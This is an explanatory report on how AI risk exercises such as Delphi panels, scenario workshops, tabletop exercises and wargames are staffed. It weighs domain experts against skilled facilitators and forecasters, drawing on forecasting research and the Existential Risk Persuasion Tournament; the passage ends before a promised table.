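# Whether AI risk exercises need domain experts or skilled facilitators

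## What AI risk exercises are and who takes part in them

AI risk exercises are organised events in which a group of people works through how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, and what governments, companies and others might do about it. Some end in a table of probabilities, some in a set of written futures, and some in a record of how a roomful of officials handled an invented crisis. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, that American research organisation alone has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people across most intellectual work.)

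Organisers of AI risk exercises have a limited budget. They can spend it on more subject knowledge, such as another virologist, another machine learning researcher, or a former official who spent a career on Chinese politics. They can also spend it on better process, such as a practised facilitator, a pilot run, some training in how to state probabilities, or time for a second round of answers. The sensible split depends on the format of the exercise, the job each recruit will do in it, and what the sponsor wants from it.

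### Four formats

To see how the formats differ, suppose an organiser is worried that a foreign state will steal the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent.

In an elicitation, organisers use a formal procedure to obtain probabilities or other estimates from people and combine them. For the theft, they would need a question whose outcome can later be judged with little dispute, such as how likely it is that a foreign state will copy the complete weights of an American company's unreleased model before the end of 2028. The best-known procedure is the Delphi, which runs over several anonymous rounds with feedback in between. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues,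 2023) traces it to RAND researchers of the late 1940s and early 1950s who wanted more accurate social and technological forecasts; since the 1980s it has been used most in medicine. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a variant of it in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy spent three hours estimating the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. "Government-led" meant that the government had to decide whether training starts and stops, and had to acquire the final model for its own purposes. The group put the probability at 34%.

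Participants in a scenario workshop write or discuss several accounts of how the future might unfold, without having to say which is most likely. For the theft, they might describe one future in which a rival laboratory catches up within months, another in which the file leaks to criminals, and a third in which the government takes over security at the companies. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise of this general kind in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* lists people from government, academia and business among the participants, and describes the findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning.

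In a tabletop exercise, participants respond to an unfolding scenario through guided discussion or role-play. The scenario usually begins after an AI model has been stolen, and participants decide whom to tell, whether to retaliate, and what to do an hour later when the model turns up on a server abroad. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's version, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The scenario is both an acute crisis for US security and a sign of the transition to a world transformed by AI. In the four runs that informed *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group, and had to recommend a response. Girven, whose RAND team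 runs these exercises, counted 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people a session.

A wargame adds opposing teams, and each team's decisions change the situation the other faces. For example, one team might guard an AI model's weights while another tries to steal them. If the defenders disconnect a data centre from the internet, the attackers can try to recruit an employee instead. Intelligence Rising, a game about rivalry in AI development, is an example of a wargame.

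Organisers use these names interchangeably. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) defines a wargame so broadly that a small seminar with no adversary counts as one. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) uses both "war game" and "tabletop exercise" for a July 2026 event in which members of the US Congress practised responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks. For staffing, the label matters less than whether anyone can act against the other players. If so, somebody has to decide what happens when two plans conflict, and that person needs to know a good deal about the subject.

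An organiser can also combine formats. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint publication of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a method that combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. Analysts break scenarios into questions that will have definite answers, watch how the forecasts move, and return to a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions.

### The jobs behind the word "expert"

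A report that "thirty experts took part" could mean almost anything, because the word covers at least five jobs:

- A panel member supplies estimates in an elicitation.
- A player makes decisions in a tabletop exercise or wargame, often in the role of somebody else.
- A scenario author writes the situation that participants will face.
- A facilitator runs the questions, turns, feedback and discussion, and does not supply the judgments.
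- An adjudicator decides what happens after the players have moved.

These jobs call for different knowledge. A panel member who estimates the chance of theft of model weights should know how such thefts happen, while a player acting as National Security Advisor benefits more from experience of White House meetings. If one of a dozen panel members makes a mistake, the other answers dilute it. But a scenario author who invents an impossible method of theft misleads all the players, because they generally take the scenario as given.

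Participants in AI risk exercises have different kinds of expertise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about AI models that help to create new biological threats. The 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. A virologist could judge whether the virus in the scenario was plausible, while an official could judge whether a government would close its borders over it. Khodyakov and colleagues note that as organisers began to use the Delphi method to consult people with a stake in a decision, they widened "expertise" to include experience as well as technical knowledge. By that standard, a manager who has been through a serious security breach is an expert on the theft of model weights, even without publications.

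Running an exercise also overlaps with shaping its content more than the job titles suggest. The conveners of a Delphi may give panellists a review of the evidence before the first questionnaire, and whoever selects that evidence influences the answers. The overlap is greater in wargames. Hogan and Brennen built software that can play open-ended games with language models in place of people, so they had to spell out what a human moderator does. Their "control" program prompts the players for their moves, works out the consequences, helps to write the opening situation and later plot developments, and answers questions about the game afterwards. One person often does all of these tasks, though only prompting the players is pure facilitation.

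How much the adjudicator must know depends on the rules. Hogan and Brennen distinguish quantitative games, in which players choose from fixed types of move and the rules determine the results, from qualitative games, in which players may propose anything possible in real life and a moderator decides what happens next. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists produced rival versions of a "Cold War Game" along these lines in the 1950s. The designers of a quantitative game put the subject knowledge into the rules months ahead, so a competent generalist can run the session, while a qualitative game needs someone in the room who has that knowledge.

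### What the exercise is for

A sponsor may want an estimate, a map of how a problem works, new options, a test of a plan, or a group of people who have learned something. In 2020 Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, described four types of policy game that serve the middle three of these purposes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) summarises the types as system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. Hogan and Brennen explain that they differ by whether the game is meant to understand a problem or address it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage. A game about the theft of AI model weights would be quite different under each type.

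| | Early research | Mature research |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | System exploration: how could a theft happen, and what would follow? | Alternative conditions: do leaders respond differently if they know who the thief is? |
| Addressing the problem | Innovation: what could a government do that nobody has yet proposed? | Evaluation: does the company's response plan meet the standard set for it? |

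System exploration draws out experts' mental models of a problem. It succeeds if the organiser leaves with an account of the actors, causes and dependencies that specialists recognise, including where those specialists disagree. The players' beliefs are the data, so the players need to know the subject, and a skilled facilitator can't make up for it if they don't.

An exercise that explores alternative conditions succeeds if the organiser can trace a difference in decisions to a difference in circumstances. The organiser has to run it repeatedly, changing one thing and holding the rest steady, so consistent facilitation and comparable groups of players are especially important. Hogan and Brennen used their software to run a border crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with one dove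 and one hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The players were language models, so the counts are weak evidence about real leaders. The design is right for this purpose, but few organisers could assemble human players 60 times.

An innovation game succeeds if it produces at least one usable option that nobody had considered before. A varied group of players should help, as should someone who knows enough to reject impossible ideas. A single session is unlikely to produce such an option, however. Bartels's article on games in military education examines the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, which advocates credit with shaping the tactics of the Pacific war. The new ideas came from repeating games many times with different scenarios, roles and rules, and from a permanent research staff who worked between the runs over years or decades.

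Evaluation means judging what participants do against a standard, so the organiser must set the standard beforehand. The plan being tested must also have a real chance of failing. That requires an adjudicator who has no stake in the plan and who knows what would happen if, for example, a company tried to revoke every employee's access in one night.

An exercise succeeds at teaching if participants leave knowing something true that they did not know before. This needs to be tested separately from enjoyment, which is weak evidence of learning because a lively game can teach falsehoods. Bartels warns that players in open role-playing games may pick up things that "are deeply reinforced through the game play, but are not actually correct". Such games suit experienced people from different specialties, who can teach each other. When players are less experienced, the instructor cannot check every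 claim they make to each other and needs time afterwards to correct the mistakes they picked up.

A sponsor who needs a probability estimate should pay for an elicitation rather than a game. Wargames "do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis", according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that is building an open archive of them; their value lies in showing how and why players reached an outcome. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* similarly advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused questions tend to produce hypotheses. If eight of ten teams in a tabletop exercise fail to contain a stolen model, that does not mean the real-world chance of failure is 80%.

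### Knowing a subject and stating a probability

Members of an elicitation panel must know the subject and also be able to express what they know as numbers, a skill the other formats mostly don't require. Winkler and Murphy drew this distinction in a 1968 paper on weather forecasting. Because a meteorologist's probability is a subjective judgment, they proposed two standards of "goodness" for it. The normative standard is whether the stated numbers obey the theory of probability and express what the forecaster believes, and the substantive standard is how well they reflect the weather. Later writers on elicitation applied these terms to people, using "substantive expertise" for knowledge of the subject and "normative expertise" for skill in turning that knowledge into probabilities.

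Domain experts are not always good at estimating probabilities. A security engineer may know data centre security well and still put the chance of a theft by 2028 at 20% and by 2030 at 15%. These estimates cannot both be right, because any theft by 2028 is also a theft by 2030. A facilitator could help by pointing out this mistake, which has nothing to do with how well the engineer knows data centres.

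Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 30%, about 30% occur. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all questions is the score:

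Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose three people each judge whether ten companies will suffer a serious intrusion this year, and three of the companies do. A generalist knows only that about three in ten companies suffer one in a typical year. Two specialists can both also identify five companies with weak defences, and all three intrusions occur among those five.

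| Panel member | Five weak companies | Five strong companies | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Careful specialist | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Overconfident specialist | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

The generalist's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but not very informative. The careful specialist is just as well calibrated, since three of the five companies given a 60% chance had an intrusion, but scores far better by knowing which companies are at higher risk. The overconfident specialist knows exactly as much but loses nearly all of that advantage through two confident errors. For an organiser deciding how to spend a budget, replacing the generalist with the careful specialist improves the score by 0.09, and teaching the overconfident specialist to say 60% improves it by 0.08. The figures are invented and real panels will differ, but the example shows why organisers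 can't choose whom to recruit on credentials alone.

A good forecast also needs more than a good score. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes consistency (how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment), quality (how well forecasts match events), and value (how much the forecast benefits people who use it to make decisions). A panel could put the risk of theft of model weights at a well-calibrated 12% and still not help a company choose between two defences.

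Scoring a specialist's answers also requires known outcomes, and AI risk has few of them. A successful theft of model weights might never be discovered, and the worst events on an organiser's list have never happened. To find out whether a specialist is careful or overconfident, the organiser has to check that person's responses to other questions that already have answers.

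## When subject knowledge makes people better judges

Organisers can rarely score specialists' judgments about AI catastrophes, but they can ask whether a specialist's work was the kind that teaches good judgment. Psychologists long disagreed about how often work does this. Some were impressed by the firefighters and nurses they watched at work, while others became sceptical of experts after comparing clinicians' predictions with simple formulas. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

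### Regular situations and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The situation must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next. The professional must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

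Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and found a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders have no such cues to learn, because any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price.

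Weather forecasting is another favourable case. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out within a day whether it rained, and can make hundreds of such forecasts a year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that earlier research had found meteorologists well calibrated on rain. But the same forecasters do worse on hail, presumably because they see less of it. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor, for example, may be excellent on unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud.

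Intelligence analysis of world politics is much less favourable for learning from experience. Situations seldom repeat, and outcomes may take years to arrive. US intelligence agencies also do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. An analyst could work for thirty years without learning how often the events they called "likely" happened.

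Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, among others, showed real skill. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. Experts tended to do better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the subject did not change while they examined it. AI keeps changing, so even a well-founded intuition about it can go out of date.

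An organiser also cannot rely on how confident a candidate sounds. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality. But people in fields with clear feedback tend to know the limits of their competence, and engineers and weather forecasters often refuse questions outside it. A specialist who declines part of a questionnaire may therefore be a better recruit than one who answers everything.

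Where cues are weak, a simple rule often does at least as well as a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the humans in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas do well largely because they give the same answer to the same facts every time. However, they need similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and many AI questions have neither.

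### Three questions about AI

Suppose an organiser wants to know the best score that any AI model will reach next year on a particular benchmark, a standard test of what models can do. This is fairly close to weather forecasting, because past scores are public, new ones appear every few months, and a researcher who follows them quickly finds out when a guess was wrong. Subject knowledge can also add information that a trend line lacks, such as news that some test questions have leaked into training data. The main risk to the forecast is a change in training methods that breaks the trend. An organiser should expect a specialist to beat a newcomer here, but should also draw the trend line and check whether the specialist beats it.

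Specialists may have had practice at judging only some parts of how a company would behave in a crisis. A security engineer who has handled dozens of break-ins has had plenty of feedback on how long it takes to shut an intruder out, but may have seen only one or two boards decide whether to tell the government, and none decide whether to switch off the company's main product. Someone who has worked at the company will know who has the authority to decide, which is valuable, but may not have watched those people decide under pressure many times. The organiser could split the question and ask each specialist only about the part he or she has had a chance to learn.

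Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 don't meet the conditions under which subject knowledge improves judgment. Extinction has never happened, nobody has received feedback on a forecast of it, and specialists do not agree on which present-day signs would point to it. A machine learning researcher can explain how a dangerous system might work and which safeguards might stop it. That knowledge is relevant, but nothing in the researcher's career has tested their ability to turn the explanation into a probability. Skilled generalists have no better claim to good judgment on this question, since their track records come from questions that resolved within months or a few years.

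### What Tetlock found about political experts

*Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports the best-known test of experts under unfavourable conditions. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, on subjects ranging from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Some questions concerned events up to five years after 1988, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or a coup would remove Gorbachev. The specialists often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

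In the main comparison in Tetlock's book, the "dilettantes" were themselves experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own area, according to a later comment by a contributor to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The study is therefore evidence that narrow specialisation added little for people who already had advanced training. Kahneman and Klein write that the specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term forecasts, but the study does not show that anyone who reads the news can replace a specialist. An organiser with three China scholars on a panel might reasonably give the next place to a scholar of another region rather than a random volunteer.

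Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" for people who explain events through one big idea and "fox" for people who draw on many smaller ones. The foxes were more accurate and less overconfident. In AI, a hedgehog might base every forecast on growth in computing power, while a fox would also consider chip supply, company finances and the politics of regulation. Experts who disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to be overconfident in their long-range forecasts within their own field and to resist admitting mistakes. They may have had more arguments for what they already believed because they knew more about the subject.

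Tetlock's study of expert forecasts can't support Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that long-term political forecasting is impossible because accidents that nobody can foresee shape history. Tetlock and colleagues note that the participants had no incentive to be accurate. Tetlock had promised them anonymity, so there were no public winners or losers. The study measured how experts forecast when little depended on their accuracy. A later project tested how well people could forecast if they tried.

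### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose leading researchers included Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Its first year began with 2,246 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. They forecast events that the intelligence agencies cared about, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers until a question closed.

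The researchers assigned people at random to different conditions, so the project provides a lot of evidence about process. Some people received about 45 minutes of training in probability, and others received none. Some worked alone, while others joined teams that shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. In the first year, one group worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. They did better than people who worked alone without that information, but worse than the teams.

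The researchers picked the 60 "superforecasters" by results. After the first year they took the five most accurate people from each of twelve experimental conditions, roughly the top 2%, and put them in five teams of twelve. If the winners had merely been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average. Mellers and colleagues found no such drift in the second year:

| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
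|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These are average Brier scores, where lower is better, for questions open at least a month. The project used the original form of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this score is double the version given earlier, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

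Midway through the time a question was open, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork cut it by about 18%. Together they cut it by 28%. But trained teams did no better than untrained ones in the first and last weeks. Some of the "untrained" people had also taken a different course the year before, which would make the effect of training look smaller than it was.

Tetlock and colleagues report that, across the tournament as a whole, training improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets improved it by about another 10%. (In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.) Better statistical methods for combining forecasts improved accuracy by 35% over a plain average. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for only about a tenth of the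 project's lead over its rivals.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasters with less than an hour of training beat untrained ones by 6% to 12% in each of the four years. The training told people to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often such events happen. Chang and colleagues give the example of the US claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East. Analysts could have had good reasons to go far above 17%, but there is no record that they considered the figure.

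In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used for each forecast. Those who cited comparison classes tended to be more accurate, but citing the course's political principles, such as working out who holds power and what they want, had no clear link with accuracy. This finding is weaker than the randomised ones because people may have cited comparison classes on questions where good ones were easy to find, and those questions may have been easier to forecast.

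The project's statistical methods gave more weight to better forecasters and to recent forecasts, then "extremised" the result by pushing the group's probability away from 50%. Suppose ten people each say 70%, each for a different reason. Someone who knew all ten reasons would probably go higher, so the plain average is too low. One correction is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. This makes less sense when everyone relies on the same evidence. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, report that such methods have generally added little for superforecasters. That may be because superforecasters already pool what they know in their teams.

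Talent mattered as well. The superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone, a much bigger gap than training or ordinary teamwork produced. But the researchers did not randomly assign half of the top performers to stay in ordinary teams, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from selection and how much from working with other strong forecasters under a flattering title. Effort also contributed, as superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) describes superforecasters as partly discovered and partly created.

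In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, political knowledge was one of the traits that predicted accuracy even among these generalists, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. One question asked whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who had read that most members were in favour might have expected a quick yes unless they also knew how easily powerful members could delay a vote. The participants knew more about politics than the general public, so the study cannot show how people with very little knowledge would have performed.

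The project is strong evidence that an hour of training, a shared workspace and a sensible way of combining answers will improve a panel. It is weaker evidence for hiring a live facilitator, because the teams worked online without a chair, following instructions on how to explain a forecast and criticise one politely. Participants could also see their scores, which few AI risk panels will ever have. Even a good process can miss surprising events. The best forecasters first put the chance of a deadly clash at sea at about 20% and then lowered it, but late in 2011 a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. On that question the trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained people working alone.

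### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Much of the interest in using generalists comes from the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than professional analysts with access to secrets. The claim first appeared in David Ignatius's November 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. An unnamed participant in the project had told him that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages.

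The study that people usually cite for this claim came later. Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, and his colleagues found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. But fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what data he had seen. They also note that the winning forecasts came from a mixed pool of regular forecasters and superforecasters. Good Judgment admits that it has no data directly comparing superforecasters with analysts, which deserves some weight because the company sells superforecasts.

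The method of combining answers probably explains a good part of the gap. The project's own prediction market was about as accurate as the analysts' market, according to technicalities and colleagues. A plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. So outside forecasters lost to the analysts, matched them or beat them by a third, depending on how their answers were combined. Nobody has published a test that applies the project's best method to the analysts' forecasts.

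The analysts may not have been experts on the questions, either. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the questions covered the whole world and participants chose which ones to answer. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. The comparison is therefore between two crowds, one of which included an unknown share of analysts working outside their field.

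Intelligence reports should be a better test of specialists, because agencies assign the work by subject. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and found that the analysts' prediction market was more accurate. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five other analysts had to convert the phrases into percentages, after making their own forecasts on the same questions. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, considered it too early to call the market more accurate. He noted a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the five analysts' readings and the accuracy of their personal forecasts. The accuracy scores given to the reports may therefore reflect the five analysts' own judgment as much as the content of the reports.

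Analysts can also do well on their own. Mandel and Alan Barnes examined more than 1,500 forecasts that an intelligence agency, apparently Canadian, made between 2005 and 2011. *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014) reports that about three-quarters were right and that the analysts were well calibrated.

A search by technicalities and colleagues for all studies comparing forecasters with experts found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers thought expertise might help more in machine learning, where predicting new abilities requires some understanding of how models work, but they were only 40% confident in their suggestion to favour specialists there. A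 newer source of evidence is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of both AI specialists and superforecasters. Its fifth wave came out in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

All these comparisons concern forecasts, so they provide little evidence about whom to seat as National Security Advisor in a tabletop exercise. One objection, in a review from NDU Press (2016), is that judgment is ultimately about what to do, and a person who predicts events well may not be good at deciding how to respond.

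### A test to apply before recruiting

An organiser can ask four questions about each item on a draft questionnaire before deciding who should answer it. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

1. **Are there at least ten comparable past cases?** If so, count how often the event happened and use that as the starting estimate. If not, treat any probability from the panel as an opinion and ask mainly for reasons.
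2. **Has the candidate made this kind of judgment many times and soon learned the result?** Ten years in AI is not enough. Forty investigated break-ins, with a known outcome for each, would be.
3. **Does a specialist know something that a careful generalist could not find out in a day or two?** If not, the money is better spent on training and on a second round of answers.
4. **Will the answer be known within about a year?** If so, people with good forecasting records are worth recruiting, whatever their field. The further away the answer is, the less those records prove.

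One example is the earlier question about whether a foreign state will steal an unreleased American model before the end of 2028. States are known to have stolen trade secrets many times but model weights rarely, if ever, and any count would miss undiscovered thefts. An experienced investigator of break-ins has had good feedback on how intruders get in and what stops them, but much less on what a foreign government will decide to attempt. The investigator also knows things that a generalist could not learn in two days. The deadline is about two years away, which is somewhat further ahead than forecasters have been shown to predict well. A sensible panel would include one or two such investigators, someone who has studied the likely thief's past operations, and several trained forecasters to turn these experts' judgments into a probability. A second machine learning researcher would add little,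 because the question depends mostly on security and on the state's intentions.

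## How well AI experts have predicted AI

Since 2022 several organisations have asked AI specialists for forecasts about AI, and enough outcomes are now known to assess the specialists' accuracy. Forecasters of every kind have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. AI specialists have often been more accurate than generalists, but their record so far is little help in judging what they say about catastrophe.

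### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose leaders include Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear or climate risk, or in long-term threats generally. The organisers wanted to know whether either group could persuade the other, and whether people who were accurate about the next few years held particular views about 2100.

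Rodriguez and Harris (2024) describe the tournament's four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Karger. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's report *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

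The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful, and set money aside to reward accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for these. Participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded this way did about as well on short-term questions as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people who got no reward. It is unknown whether the method improves forecasts about 2100. The institute mainly reports participants' own beliefs, which were not tied to any reward.

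Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. The AI experts' medians come from about 30 people, so recruiting a few different experts could have changed the medians.

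The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups agreed almost exactly on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, which suggests that experts don't simply give higher numbers for any frightening event. Forecasters can base their estimates of natural risks on a long geological record, but they have no such record for AI.

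Only part of the disagreement was about timing. The experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A sixfold gap remained, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. The sceptics argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill, and they expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried participants thought people would hand over control for the sake of efficiency. AI experts also gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

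Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no embarrassing result is likely soon. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

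The way the tournament ran probably contributed as well. Much of the argument took place in written comment threads, months after the start, when many participants had lost energy. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger read some excellent exchanges, and others that reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would put more structure into the debate next time, but a later project by the institute, in which worried and sceptical participants argued for 50 hours or more, also produced little agreement. A good facilitator could have raised the standard of the arguments, but there is little reason to think the two groups would have reached the same forecast.

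An organiser who needs a number may not have to choose between the groups. Clancy's report weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers, and its results depend heavily on whose forecasts it uses. Karger advises trying both sets of forecasts. If a decision comes out the same at 0.38% and at 3%, the disagreement does not matter for that decision. For example, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

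### Scoring the forecasts that came due

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

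Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the difference between any two groups of participants, but even the medians did not beat extending the trend. Based on these 38 questions, an organiser gains more from combining a decent number of forecasts, and from plotting the trend first, than from choosing between specialists and generalists.

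AI was an exception to the rule that things change slowly. Four of the questions were about what AI models would achieve. Three concerned performance on the tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what occurred.

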